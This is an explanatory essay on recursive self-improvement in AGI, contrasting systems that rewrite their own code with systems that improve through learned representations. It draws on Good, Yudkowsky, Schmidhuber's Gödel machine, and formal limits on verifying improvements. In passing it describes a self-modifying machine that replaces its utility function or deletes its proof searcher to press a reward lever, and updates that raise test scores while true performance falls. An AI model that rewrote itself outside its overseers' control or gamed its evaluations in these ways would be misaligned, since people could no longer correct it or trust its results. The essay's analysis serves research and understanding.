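# Recursive self-improvement in AGI: must a system rewrite its own low-level code, or can it improve through learned representations alone?

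## What a system can change when it changes itself

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which a system's improvements make it better at producing further improvements. The idea dates to the 1960s, when the mathematician I. J. Good suggested that a sufficiently capable machine could help design a more capable successor. It has since been central to thinking about artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI with abilities about as broad as a person's). People disagree about what such a system would have to change. Some hold that it must rewrite its low-level code. Others think it could keep improving by changing only what it has learned, and a few think the distinction between code and learning is the wrong one to focus on.

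Suppose a program schedules jobs in a workshop, starting with the rule of doing the shortest job first. Customers complain about late deliveries, so the program tests other rules on records from past weeks. It finds that fewer jobs run late if it always takes the one with the earliest deadline, and it stores that rule in place of the old one. Some of the jobs it schedules are trials of further planning rules. Those now finish on time too, so the next improvement arrives sooner. The program has become better at planning and a little better at improving its planning, but the code that reads the rule and carries it out is still exactly what the programmers installed.

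That unchanged code is an interpreter, a fixed program or mechanism that reads other structures as instructions and carries them out. The interpreter, the machine code below it and the chip below that make up the substrate, meaning the levels that stay fixed while a system runs and learns. (In a person, the substrate is neurons.) The deadline rule is a learned representation, which is structure that a system acquired from experience rather than from a designer. The dispute is over whether the workshop program could go on like this indefinitely or would eventually have to change its own interpreter.

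Self-modification is a wider term than self-improvement, covering any change a system makes to its own workings, useful or not. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) borrows the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's example of a polymorphic virus, which alters its own code without necessarily getting better at anything.

Some definitions of "recursive" are stricter than others. Turchin (2018), in *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety*, requires only a series of self-improvements in which later steps use the results of earlier ones. Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, require that what the system kept from past improvements make its next revision better, and that the improver, the part of a system that proposes, tests and keeps changes, use what it gained to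 help produce its own next improvement. The workshop program would meet Turchin's definition as soon as a second new rule built on the first. It meets the stricter definition, if at all, only because of those trials on its job list, since without them it would get better at scheduling but still look for rules in the same way.

Neither test mentions code. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly interprets Good's idea as a feedback process in technological development, which need not be a single program rewriting itself.

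### The levels, from hardware up

A present-day AI system could change itself at roughly seven levels. The lowest is hardware, with only the fixed laws of physics beneath it. A system might order chips suited to the arithmetic it does most. Turchin's example is Google's tensor processing unit, a chip for neural networks. Turchin guesses that this kind of change brings a gain of 100 to 1,000 times, with a wait of at least a month for manufacturing.

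The next level is machine code, the instructions that the processor runs directly. A compiler, a program that translates human-readable code into machine code, can translate and optimize its own source code without changing the chip or the set of instructions it accepts. Turchin estimates that the gain levels off at about 20 per cent.

The interpreter, or runtime, is the layer above machine code. The Python interpreter, for example, reads a Python program and carries it out. A neural network's runtime is the code that multiplies its inputs by its weights. A system could swap in a Python interpreter that identifies the passages it runs most often and translates them into machine code once, instead of rereading them every time. Python programs would then give the same answers faster, and the processor would still accept the same instructions.

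The learning rule is the procedure that turns experience into changes in learned representations. In neural networks it is usually some form of gradient descent. For each weight *w*, the procedure works out how fast the error *E* rises as that weight rises, and then moves the weight a small step the other way:

*w*(new) = *w*(old) − η × ∂*E*/∂*w*

Here η is the size of the step. A change at this level might alter η or replace the whole formula. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues gave the learning rule adjustable parameters in 1991, so that a system could learn the rule itself. The runtime underneath stays fixed, and so does whatever outer procedure tunes those parameters.

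Weights are the numbers in a neural network that training adjusts. Luo and colleagues use the example of a robot arm that keeps missing the same grasp. Its policy, the network that turns camera images into motor commands, may never produce the motion needed to recover from a failed attempt. An expert can demonstrate the motion, and training then adjusts the weights until the policy produces it. The learning rule that makes these adjustments stays the same.

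Working memory holds the text of a model's input during one task and the intermediate results the model has computed from it. A language model shown four sentences in an invented code, with translations, may well be able to translate a fifth. This improvement from examples in the input is called in-context learning, and it doesn't change the model's weights. Ren and colleagues leave working memory out of their description of an agent's lasting make-up because the agent typically discards it once the task is over.

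Stored knowledge and methods last longer. Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, writes small JavaScript programs for the skills it needs, tests them and keeps them in a growing library. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that none of this modifies the language model that writes the programs. That model is frozen, meaning its weights no longer change.

The same failure can often be fixed at several levels. If the robot arm is missing its grasp because its internal model of contact classifies a light touch as a firm hold, it needs to refit that model to better data. If it recovered from this same failure last week but kept no record, saving a recovery routine would be enough. If it keeps choosing the wrong kind of repair, Luo and colleagues argue that it should change its learning procedure, which covers how it chooses attempts to record, scores them and trains on the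 results.

For agents that use language models, Ren and colleagues represent the upper levels with two symbols. An agent at time *t* is *A*ₜ = (θₜ, Σₜ), where θ is the model's weights and Σ is the scaffold (called a harness in some papers), meaning the prompts, tools, memory and ordinary code that surround the model and make it an agent. Some methods update only θ, which is slow and expensive but tends to help across many tasks. Others update only Σ, which is quicker and easier to undo.

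Researchers have long made such rankings. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, described five levels, with code at the bottom and deliberation at the top. Recent authors disagree on the order. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026), a survey of AI agents that write software, treats changing the weights as the deepest intervention, deeper than changing the scaffold code. Zhang and colleagues treat scaffold code as the most fundamental layer, deeper than the weights.

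Calling either the weights or the scaffold code "deeper" has no clear meaning, because neither runs on the other. The weights run on a runtime that multiplies matrices, and the scaffold code runs on something like a Python interpreter. The runtimes, the machine code and the chip are deeper than both, but experiments that modify weights or scaffold code mostly do not change them.

### Program on one level, data on the next

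The same change can also look different at different levels of description. Thórisson, Nivel and colleagues (2012) explain this in *Approaches and Assumptions of Self-Programming in Achieving Artificial General Intelligence*. At any moment a system has a finite set *A* of primitive actions. A program is a structure of these actions, and data are the parts that the system cannot execute. What counts as program or data depends on the level. A Python file is a program to the person programming in Python, but to the people who maintain the interpreter it is a string of characters that their program reads as input. A level of interpretation is a level of description at which a system's states count as a program, and the same change can be new code at one level and new data at the level below.

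Douglas Hofstadter gave the best-known account of what a program changes when it changes itself in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979). Chapter XX considers programs in LISP, a language in which a program is itself a list and can edit its own text as it would any other list. Such a program appears to change itself when viewed at the LISP level, but one level down, the only program running is the LISP interpreter, and the supposed self-changes are changes to data.

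The workshop program is small enough to follow at both levels. Suppose it keeps its planning rule as a list of two words (the notation is a simplified LISP):

```
(next-job shortest)
```

The interpreter processes this list the same way every time. It looks up the built-in operation named by the first word, sorts the waiting jobs by the property named by the second, and returns the job at the top. Two jobs come in. A chair repair takes one hour and is due in five hours, and a table takes three hours and is due in three. The rule puts the chair first, so the table is ready at hour four, an hour late.

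The program also holds a second list:

```
(if-late (replace shortest earliest-due))
```

The interpreter reads this one in the same way, finds that a job was late, and swaps a word in the planning rule:

```
(next-job earliest-due)
```

The next day the same two jobs come in. The table goes first and is ready at hour three, just in time. The chair is ready at hour four, with an hour to spare.

At the level of the rules, the program rewrote part of its own code, replacing a poor planning method with a better one after the poor one led to bad results. The same event can also be described at the level of the interpreter. A loop of instructions read some lists and followed them, which changed the contents of a memory cell from `shortest` to `earliest-due` without changing any instruction in the loop. Both descriptions are correct, and an argument over which one describes what "really" happened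 would be about words.

A third list could also edit the list that did the editing, for instance so that it waits for three late jobs before it swaps anything. That would change how the program improves, but at the level of memory it would be the same kind of change as the others, an altered memory cell.

Hofstadter thought people were built in a similar way. People change their mental rules, and the rules by which they change those rules, but all of these are software. Of the hardware underneath, he wrote, "Neurons run in the same simple way the whole time." He illustrated this with M. C. Escher's lithograph *Drawing Hands*, in which two hands draw each other, though Escher drew both. Hofstadter compared the neurons to Escher and called them the "inviolate substrate".

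A brain, unlike a frozen model, changes the strength of the connections between its neurons as it learns. But the way a neuron fires and the way experience strengthens or weakens a connection stay roughly the same. In a machine, these correspond to the runtime and the learning rule.

An unchanged interpreter still determines which operations a program can use directly. The edit to the planning rule worked because the interpreter already had an operation called `earliest-due`. Otherwise, the program would have had to build that operation from the ones it had. Thórisson and colleagues describe three grades of self-programming. At the lowest, a system only composes programs from its primitive actions. At the next, it also generates new primitives. At the highest, it changes the principles by which it does both, which can mean replacing programs that its designers gave it. The number of levels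 in a system is always finite. Thórisson and colleagues say that adding levels makes a system more flexible, but also less stable and harder to analyse.

### Three meanings of "learned representations alone"

The claim that a system could improve itself through learned representations alone can describe three different arrangements, and a good argument about one may not apply to another.

On what might be called the weights reading, self-improvement changes a system's weights but not its learning rule, as repeated rounds of ordinary machine learning do. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) uses the term fixed-process learning for cases where the improvement process, φ, stays the same from one round to the next (φₜ₊₁ = φₜ). As *Agentic Robotics* (2026) notes, a robot's training loop can repeatedly update its policy under that condition without changing how it makes revisions.

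Whether learning counts as a system changing its own program depends on the definition. Thórisson and colleagues exclude it, arguing that adjusting parameters inside a program does not compose a program from actions. Turchin observes that definitions of self-improving AI usually exclude learning, but adds that for neural networks, learning and changing the program are much alike. Learning can still produce strong results. Turchin's example is AlphaZero, a game-playing program that surpassed the best human players after training against itself for several hours, without recursion.

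On the memory reading, the weights are frozen and only working memory or stored material changes. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) describes a robot system that keeps every weight fixed and improves a separate file of skills. The paper says this system differs from systems that retrain in where it adapts, and that the contrast is not "learning versus no learning". That seems right, and it is easy to forget when a paper reports that its model never changed.

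On this reading, how long a change lasts matters a great deal. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers and sorts the methods that work during deployment by how long their effects last. When a model improves an answer by criticising its own draft, the improvement is lost at the end of the episode, but changes to the scaffold and its stored skills can accumulate indefinitely. A model that improves only within a conversation has to start again in the next one, so it has little to build on.

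Scaffold code is hard to classify. STOP, a system that *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) discusses, applies a code-improving program to that program's own source, while the language model it calls stays fixed. This is rewriting code, but it is also a change to stored text, with a frozen model, an ordinary interpreter and an ordinary chip underneath. The system can therefore rewrite its own code without the model learning anything new. A strict version of the memory reading, which includes notes and skills but not scaffold code, would exclude STOP.

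On the learned-learner reading, the system learns a new learning procedure. The other readings concern where the system stores the change, so this one is compatible with either. The new procedure can be stored in weights. Ren and colleagues describe in-context learning as effectively a form of meta-learning, or learning to learn. Gradient descent slowly shapes the weights over a long training run, and the trained network then uses a different process, within a single new task, to learn from examples in its input.

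The change can also be in stored text or code. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* describes a system that revises its reward code (the code that scores a robot's attempts during training), keeps the revision and uses it to train its next policy. The program that generates the code stays fixed. Turchin goes further and allows that an AI might replace its "master algorithm", the main principle of its thinking, without rewriting any code, if it can carry out the new principle at a higher level. A person can similarly switch from thinking in symbols to thinking in mathematics.

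According to *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence*, recursion in the stricter sense depends on whether a change that the system keeps alters how it produces the next improvement, not on whether the change is in weights, memory or code. The agent in *EvoAgent* (2026) clearly does not meet this condition. It updates a profile of its user, a long-term memory and a set of skills, but its weights stay frozen and its review prompts, extraction rules and update logic stay as the developers wrote them. The paper accordingly does not claim recursive self-improvement.

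Positive cases are harder to establish because a system can change its improver without making it a better one. Luo and colleagues found robots whose improvers had gained new knowledge or tools, but no study that isolated a gain due to the recursion itself. They propose testing for such a gain with an experiment that runs for two rounds of revision.

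## The case that a system must rewrite its own code

The argument began with machines that design other machines. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better one. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. In an earlier version of the argument, Good (1962) imagined educating a machine, teaching it how it was built, and asking it to design a larger and more economical one.

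Such a machine could build a successor from scratch without changing its own code. Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, but he wrote of later ones, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" Some recent writers also use the term "recursive self-improvement" broadly. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* applies it even to cases in which people still do almost all of the work.

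Yudkowsky made a narrower and stronger claim in *Recursive Self-Improvement* (2008), an essay from a public debate with the economist Robin Hanson. He began by tracing the causes of a bridge. Natural selection built the human brain, the brain's circuitry did the thinking that produced science, science produced a theory of gravity, and an engineer used the theory to design the bridge. Yudkowsky called the process that builds the mind the metacognitive level, and the mind's own algorithms the cognitive level. Science is metaknowledge, or knowledge about how to find things out. The theory of gravity is knowledge, and the bridge is the object level. He ordered these levels by cause and effect, so they don't match the stack of hardware, machine code and interpreter.

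Yudkowsky wrote that "inventing science is not rewriting your neural circuitry." In his view, a physicist knows far more than a hunter-gatherer but remembers and reasons with much the same equipment. People overlook that equipment because they can't watch it work. They notice when a new theory improves their predictions, but not how well the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory, stores the theory, or how much a slightly better hippocampus would help.

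Yudkowsky used two comparisons to argue that cognitive algorithms matter. The human brain is about three times as large as expected for a primate of human size, a modest difference compared with the gap in ability between people and chimpanzees. And when programmers gave early AI systems large stores of facts without good algorithms for using them, the systems showed almost no intelligence. Both comparisons suggest that better cognitive algorithms help a great deal, but neither shows how much further improvement is possible beyond the human level. Yudkowsky pointed out that there were no visible diminishing returns as natural selection produced human intelligence. A commenter replied that conditions may have favoured intelligence for a while in one line of apes.

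### A loop that includes the machinery

Suppose someone asks an AI to write a better algorithm than X for storing and retrieving memories. This is an ordinary programming job, like writing a chess program. But if the AI's own memory runs on X, it can install the result, X+1, in itself. It then does all its later work with a better memory, including the search for X+2. In Yudkowsky's terms, the object level and the metacognitive level have become the same thing. The AI now also does the job of designing its own mind, which natural selection did for people and programmers did for earlier AI.

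He compared the difference to reinvesting interest. A $100 bond that pays 10 per cent a year brings in $300 over thirty years if the owner spends every payment. If the owner puts each payment into more bonds on the same terms, the gain is about $1,645. In the first case the total *y* grows with time alone, and in the second its growth depends on how large it already is:

*y* = *m* × *t*  becomes  d*y*/d*t* = *m* × *y*

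The second equation describes exponential growth. Yudkowsky didn't think equations like these could describe a real self-improving AI. He used them to explain why he would not extend past trends into a future with a loop that the past lacked.

The strength of a self-improvement loop matters as well as its existence. In a follow-up essay, Yudkowsky suggested testing this by giving the process a push and seeing whether it speeds up. Engineers at Intel used computers to design computer chips, but he guessed that giving them machines ten years newer or older would change the doubling time of chip performance only from about eighteen months to about seventeen or nineteen. If the engineers were themselves programs running on those chips, each doubling in speed would halve the wait for the next.

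Rewriting code does not guarantee a strong self-improvement loop either. A compiler that optimizes itself gets faster once and then has nothing left to improve. EURISKO, an early AI program that could revise its own rules for finding rules, made a few useful changes and then stalled. Yudkowsky expected a self-rewriting AI either to stall in the same way or to improve very fast, because anything in between would need returns to diminish at exactly the right rate. The commenter Phil Goetz objected that this holds only if the process has no negative feedback. Yudkowsky answered that the limits on human progress, such as bureaucracy, come from human failings that an AI would not share. That addresses the social limits, but slow experiments and scarce hardware would hold back an AI too.

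In this view, a system must rewrite its own code to gain one kind of feedback loop, which Yudkowsky argued would matter more than the rest. He did not argue that a system with fixed cognitive algorithms would stop improving, and he accepted that human knowledge had grown at something like an exponential rate while brains stayed roughly constant.

### What has to change

Will Pearson objected in the comments that brains are not constant. People grow new hippocampal cells throughout life, and in blind people who read braille, the brain areas devoted to the fingers expand. Yudkowsky replied that by "constant brains" he meant brains whose adaptation algorithms stay constant, such as a fixed way of rewiring connections in response to reward, even if the connections themselves change.

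This reply makes the learning rule the point in dispute. By Yudkowsky's standard, a neural network can change all its weights in training and still count as constant, as long as gradient descent changes them in the same way throughout. The standard is less demanding than the phrase "low-level code" suggests. Memory algorithm X could be a Python file, which an AI could replace without changing the Python interpreter or the machine code below it. On this view, a system must change the procedures by which it learns, remembers and searches.

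Pearson objected that nobody knew how deep adaptation in the brain goes, or whether a constant algorithm underlies it. Evolution's method of adaptation itself varies, since organisms differ in how they pass on genes and how fast they reproduce. If the brain's method also varies, people are a poor example of what a fixed learning rule can do.

Ramana Kumar, an AGI safety researcher at DeepMind, drew a similar line in an interview in *The Unavoidable Problem of Self-Improvement in AI* (Creighton, 2019). Kumar said that ordinary machine learning is a kind of self-improvement, because a system gets better at its tasks as it trains, but not true self-improvement, because the system can't fundamentally change its own design. For a dramatic gain, such as a new range of skills, people had to supply new code and a new training algorithm.

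AlphaZero fits that description, since more games of Go would not have led it to invent a better training method. But Kumar was describing the systems of 2019, and he did not claim that self-rewriting was the only way to AGI. He thought people might also get there by running existing methods on faster hardware. He added that very capable agents, once they existed, would be able to modify themselves explicitly, whether or not self-modification had produced them.

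### Turning knowledge into machinery

Hal Finney, a professional programmer, doubted in the same thread that "write a better memory algorithm" was a well-defined task. He argued that a new algorithm might store memories better but retrieve them worse, and that even a clear gain might only save time, as a faster database does, without making the system smarter. Yudkowsky replied that a reasonably sophisticated AI would know what it used its memory for, and could judge the trade-off by how it affected its other work.

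James Andrix gave Finney a more general answer. He argued that an AI could take whatever it has learned to do by slow, deliberate thought and write it into its own code, so that it no longer has to think it through. In his example, an AI might use a general learning algorithm to learn to tell dog breeds apart, then trace its own processing to find out how it recognises each breed. The general algorithm probably wasn't ideal for learning about dogs, so the procedure it produced is probably not very efficient, and the AI could replace it with a better one. It could do the same with everything else it learns, including what it learns about programming.

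Perhaps the best reason to think that access to code matters, even for a system that learns well, is that the system can build what it learns about thinking into the code it runs on. Without that access, it has to apply the knowledge afresh each time, using the same code as before. How much time this saves depends on how slowly the learned version runs.

The weak point is the tracing, which Andrix noted people can't do because they have no access to their own algorithms. Zhang and colleagues set a similar condition for AI, that a system can modify itself completely only if it can recover and change an adequate description of its own structure. For a language model without a scaffold, that description has to cover the weights and the mechanisms that run them. The researchers found no evidence that current models have such complete access. Being able to read a file of weights is not enough,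 because reading them doesn't by itself explain how the model works.

A commenter named Drucker raised a more basic difficulty. In any nontrivial program, he wrote, nobody can replace one piece and expect the whole to keep working. A mind would be even harder to modify because its parts depend so heavily on one another. He thought an AI that modified its own brain would progress slowly and leave many more dead AIs than live ones. Programmers could avoid this by building the system from cleanly separated modules, but Drucker thought modular systems were too inefficient for an early AI.

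The replies answered the mechanical part of the objection well. Programmers have been replacing parts of running LISP programs for decades, and telephone switches accept upgrades without going offline. An AI could also restart. As for efficiency, a compiler can merge separate modules into one fast program, so the AI could edit a modular version of its code and run the merged one. Yudkowsky added that an AI with insight into its own code would not be changing pieces at random. He conceded that a badly written AI might well be the tangle that Drucker described, and that it would probably gain little from self-improvement.

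Hanson later made a version of the objection that these replies don't answer. He argued that minds are like cities, which work well because of many details that depend on one another. New York's layout dates from the age of horses and typewriters, and a city designed today could in principle work better. But nobody understands New York well enough to know which changes would improve it, so cities improve gradually, and Hanson expected the same of minds. Being able to install new parts while running doesn't help a system that can't tell which parts to install.

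### The Gödel machine

A system could avoid bad changes by proving that each change is worth making before it makes it. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) sets out a design for such a system and is the most thorough account of what rewriting one's own code would involve.

The machine's entire memory is a string of bits, *s*, which holds its program along with all its data. At each tick of the clock, a fixed function *F* works out the next contents of memory from the present contents and the state of the surroundings:

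*s*(*t*) = *F*(*s*(*t* − 1), *Env*(*t* − 1))

The initial program has two parts. One deals with the outside world and can be any ordinary problem solver, good or bad. The other, the proof searcher, looks for rewrites it can prove useful.

The searcher needs axioms to prove anything, so Schmidhuber includes them in the initial program. They describe what each hardware instruction does to memory, what resources the machine's actions use, which inputs count as reward, and whatever the designers know about the environment. They also state the initial contents of memory, including the program itself. A program can describe itself without circularity because it can contain instructions for printing its own text. The axioms also define a utility function *u*, typically the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life.

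The searcher works by running large numbers of small programs called proof techniques, whose output is a proof. A technique can add to a proof only through a few built-in instructions, such as one that copies in an axiom and one that applies a rule of inference, so it can't insert a false step. It can also propose a rewrite, which Schmidhuber calls a *switchprog*. The proof it is looking for is of a "target theorem", which says that at some time *t*₁ shortly ahead:

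*u*(switch to the new program) > *u*(keep running the present one)

Suppose the workshop program were a Gödel machine that earned one point for each job finished on time, and that the chair and the table were the only jobs it would ever have. Under its present rule, it would start the chair at opening time. The table would then be late whatever it did afterwards, and it would earn one point. If it switched to the earliest-deadline rule just before opening, it would finish both jobs on time and earn two. It could prove this in a few lines of arithmetic, so it would make the switch. In a real workshop nobody knows what customers will order next week, so the axioms would have to describe the chances of different orders, and the proof would be much harder.

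The theorem compares switching to a rewrite with continuing to run the present program, which would keep searching and might find a better rewrite later. A proof that switching is better therefore also shows that it is better than waiting. From this Schmidhuber derives that every rewrite the machine makes is globally optimal, judged by its utility function and provided that its axioms are consistent. The value of a rewrite includes its effect on later rewrites, so one proof covers the improvement, the improvement of the improver, and so on. The machine does not always have to calculate the utilities, since it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of part of the searcher is worth the short time it takes, whatever the exact gain.

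Once it has a proof, the machine transfers control to the new program, which may overwrite the problem solver, the axioms or the proof searcher. It may also replace the utility function, but only if the replacement is better according to the old one. If pressing a single lever forever yields the most reward, the machine might delete the proof searcher and press the lever. If its expected lifetime were a hundred years, it might find a proof that it should spend the first ten building faster hardware.

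Schmidhuber stresses that the design contains no unmodifiable software. But the function *F* stays fixed, as do the parts of memory reserved for the hardware, such as the clock. Every rewrite produces a new string of bits, which the same *F* acts on at the next tick. The system would also have to design any new hardware on the old hardware. This surely counts as a system that rewrites its own code, so the view requires that a system be able to change all of its software, including the learning rule, but not that it change every level.

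When a commenter brought up the Gödel machine in 2008, Yudkowsky accepted it as an example of the loop he had described. But he thought the problem was harder than Schmidhuber seemed to believe, and he suspected that some of Schmidhuber's suggestions would hamper the machine with a protected level.

### Why nobody has built a practical one

One obstacle is how long it takes to find the first proof. The initial searcher gives each proof technique a share of its time according to a starting probability, which can fall steeply with the technique's length. With ten possible instructions, a technique of twenty instructions starts at 1 in 10²⁰. Even if that technique needed only a microsecond to produce its proof, the search might take millions of years to give it that much time. Schmidhuber proves that this delay doesn't grow with the difficulty of the task. The machine could in principle reduce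 the delay by rewriting its searcher, but only after it has found a useful proof. He left open which ready-made theorems a practical machine would need at the start.

Many good changes also have no available proof. Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. If the value of an improvement is one of those truths, the machine has to ignore it. Schmidhuber replies that people are in the same position, but in practice people adopt changes on much weaker evidence. An engineer will normally use a new training method without a proof if it did better in all twenty trials.

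Proofs about a successor's reasoning also face a problem called the Löbian obstacle. By Löb's theorem, a consistent formal system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true" only for statements it can already prove. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) discusses the obstacle for a chain of agents, each of which must prove that creating the next one will achieve a goal. An agent can't prove in general that whatever its successor proves by the same methods is true. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) points out that a machine about to modify itself can't even affirm that its present reasoning is sound. One way around this is to restrict which parts of its source code the machine may rewrite, but that fits awkwardly with the view that it should be able to rewrite all of its software.

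People who build working systems have mostly stopped requiring proof that a change is an improvement. In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) note that such proofs are hard to obtain for learning systems, whose designers judge them on noisy data. Their framework accepts a change when the statistical evidence is strong enough, and limits the total risk of error across all changes. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) describes the Darwin Gödel Machine as rewriting an agent's code and relying on benchmark scores, while the underlying models stay frozen. Zhang and colleagues conclude that no deployed system has convincingly reached what Yampolskiy calls strong self-improvement, in which a system improves its underlying ability to improve.

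Tests also have limits. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) considers an automatic gate that must always reach a verdict on whether a proposed program is better than the current one, and shows that no such gate can accept every real improvement and reject everything else. The proof constructs a candidate program that runs the gate on itself, then works properly if the gate rejects it and fails if the gate approves it. Either verdict is therefore wrong. Adding randomness doesn't help. The Gödel machine avoids the contradiction by passing over any improvement it can't prove.

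A gate can be reliable if it only has to judge a limited number of candidates by a test of limited length, but the guarantee then covers only the test score. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates in which the test score rises at every step while true performance falls. In their model, an agent is a trained network together with its code, and a proposed update can be a patch, a new set of weights or a rewritten prompt. A system that changed only what it had learned would therefore face the same problem.

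## The case that learned representations are enough

Alan Turing hoped that most of a machine's mind could come from teaching. In 1950 he estimated that sixty people, each writing a thousand digits of program a day, would need about fifty years to write an intelligent program outright. He suggested writing a "child machine" and educating it instead. He hoped a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". In *Self-improving AI*, J. Storrs Hall (2007) estimated that teaching such a machine would take less than one per cent of the work of programming the adult mind directly.

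An educated machine could go on to study how it learns. People who think learned representations are enough believe that it could keep improving in this way with no change to the mechanism underneath. Their argument has four premises:

1. A general learner can acquire any program that its resources (memory, time and experience) allow.
2. Ways of thinking and ways of learning are programs, so a general learner can acquire better ones than it has.
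3. It can use the better ones to find better ones still.
4. None of this changes its substrate.

If all four are true, a system can improve itself recursively through learned representations alone.

Premise 1 starts from the fact that a small set of basic operations can carry out any program, given enough memory and time. This is why nobody needs a new chip to run a new app. Suppose the workshop program's interpreter had no operation for sorting jobs by deadline, but could compare two numbers, swap two items in a list and repeat. The program could still sort the jobs by comparing neighbouring ones and swapping any pair in which the later deadline came first. If the list had the chair, due in five hours, above the table, due in three, one swap would put the table on top. But a learner also has to find the program, which is the harder part of premise 1.

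Premise 2 implies that a method of study is also a program. For example, "After three late jobs, try every rule on last month's records" is a list of instructions that a system can store, follow and replace, much as it would a rule about chairs. Hofstadter thought of people's mental rules the same way.

One commenter on LessWrong, an online forum where much of this debate took place, gave the extreme example of a machine that couldn't edit its source code but might learn to use its memory as a storage device and its beliefs as the logic gates of an imaginary processor. It could then rewrite anything that ran on that processor.

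Such a processor would be very slow, and speed is a problem for premise 2 more generally. A cleverer way of thinking is no better in practice if the fixed interpreter takes a hundred times as long to run it. The weak point in premise 1 is that the learning rule that searches for programs is also fixed, and there may be useful programs it would never find.

### The search for a universal learner

Hall asked whether learning has something like the universality of computers, a level of ability at which a program can improve itself without limit. Building an equal is not enough, because if people build an AI as intelligent as a person and that AI builds another of the same kind, neither AI is smarter than its builder. Speed is not enough either. Hall expected that ten years after the first human-level AI, the same software on equally expensive hardware would run a thousand times faster than a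 person and finish a college course in ten minutes. But it might still understand only what the slower version would have understood eventually.

The nearest thing to a proof that a universal learner is possible comes from Solomonoff induction, a method of prediction that Ray Solomonoff devised in the 1960s. It considers every program that could have produced the data so far, and gives each one a weight that halves with every extra bit of length:

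weight of a program = 2^(−its length in bits)

Suppose the data are 0101010101. A 20-bit program might print 01 forever, and a 30-bit program might print 01 five times and then print only ones. The shorter program has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times the weight of the longer one. If these were the only candidates, the method would give odds of about a thousand to one that the next digit is 0.

Given enough data, this method will learn any regularity that a program could produce. No computer can run it exactly, and Hall pointed out that this is unavoidable, because anyone with a computable predictor that always succeeded could use it to generate a sequence that contradicted every prediction. Hall called the result only suggestive. Computers can approximate the method, and there seems to be no fixed limit on how much the approximations can improve. That supports premise 1 in the very long run. But there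 are about 10³⁰ possible strings of 100 bits, so a learner that tried them all would take far too long.

A practical learner therefore has to favour some explanations over others. This preference is called its inductive bias. A stronger bias helps the learner learn faster when the bias is right, but makes it miss more when the bias is wrong. If the workshop program considered only rules that sort by a single property, it would quickly choose between shortest-first and earliest-deadline but never find a rule that combined length and deadline. Some critics conclude that any learner fast enough to be useful is too narrow to be general, which would make premise 1 false.

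Hall answered that a scientist can get stuck with the wrong bias, but a community can search through many biases and keep the ones that fit some part of the world. Hall cited Alfred Wegener, who moved his field forward by proposing continental drift against the orthodoxy of his time. One scientist's memory and lifespan are limited, while science as a whole has no obvious upper bound on what it can learn. If engineers can build a machine with human-level intelligence, they can build a community of them. Hall found this the most convincing argument for universality, and also a reason to expect slower progress, since a single human-level AI would not be enough to start the process.

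The argument depends on scientific progress having no limit, but people know only that it has not reached one yet. Scientists also build telescopes and computers, so learning does not account for all of their progress. A LessWrong wiki entry that shares its title with Yudkowsky's essay, *Recursive Self-Improvement* (2025), classes human progress as self-improvement but "not recursive". It predicts that people with unmodified brains would eventually need more than a lifetime of study to make a new discovery, which is an objection to premise 3. Specialisation postpones this problem for people, and an AI with no fixed lifespan could postpone it for longer, though it would still need room to store what it had learned.

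### Cannell's universal learning machine

In 2015 Jacob Cannell described a general learner in more detail in a LessWrong essay about how the brain works. Cannell's universal learning machine starts with a prior, a utility function and a learning algorithm. The prior is a set of starting probabilities for the programs the machine might run. The utility function scores how well things are going, and the learning algorithm revises the probabilities with experience.

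The machine runs continuously. At each step it receives an observation, spends some computation on revising its probabilities, and acts through the internal program it has learned so far. In Cannell's idealized version, the probabilities are proportional to expected utility:

*P*(program) ∝ expected utility of running the program

Suppose the workshop program were a machine of this kind, with only two rules to compare and equal prior probabilities for each. If it estimates that the shortest-first rule would finish one of the two jobs on time and the earliest-deadline rule would finish both, it assigns them probabilities of one third and two thirds. Further orders would shift these probabilities. A realistic machine would have too many possible programs to list, so it would have to approximate the calculation. Cannell described each update as an approximate "Bayesian" self-improvement, referring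 to the standard method of revising probabilities using evidence.

A new machine of this type would contain little except its learning machinery. Cannell thought a small prior was best and pointed to deep learning, in which designers choose a network's layout and a few settings, and training determines the rest. Cannell named the Neural Turing Machine and Memory Networks as early examples of simple universal learners. In both, a neural network learns to control a separate memory.

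Cannell said that the machine's defining feature was "continuous recursive self-improvement". It improves its results in the outside world and also the internal process it uses to improve them. The reasoning is that a system that can make many decisions can also make decisions about itself. The workshop program has to decide which job to do next, but it could also decide which rule to test next and how many weeks of records to test it on. Those choices affect how many jobs finish on time, so the same algorithm can learn to make them well.

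The learning algorithm never changes, however, so by the standard Yudkowsky used for brains, Cannell's machine would count as constant no matter how much it learned. It improves itself recursively only if what it has learned affects how it learns later, for instance by helping it choose what to study. People seem to learn this way, since a student who has learned to take good notes gets more out of the next lecture. But the definition of a universal learning machine doesn't guarantee that it would learn this way too.

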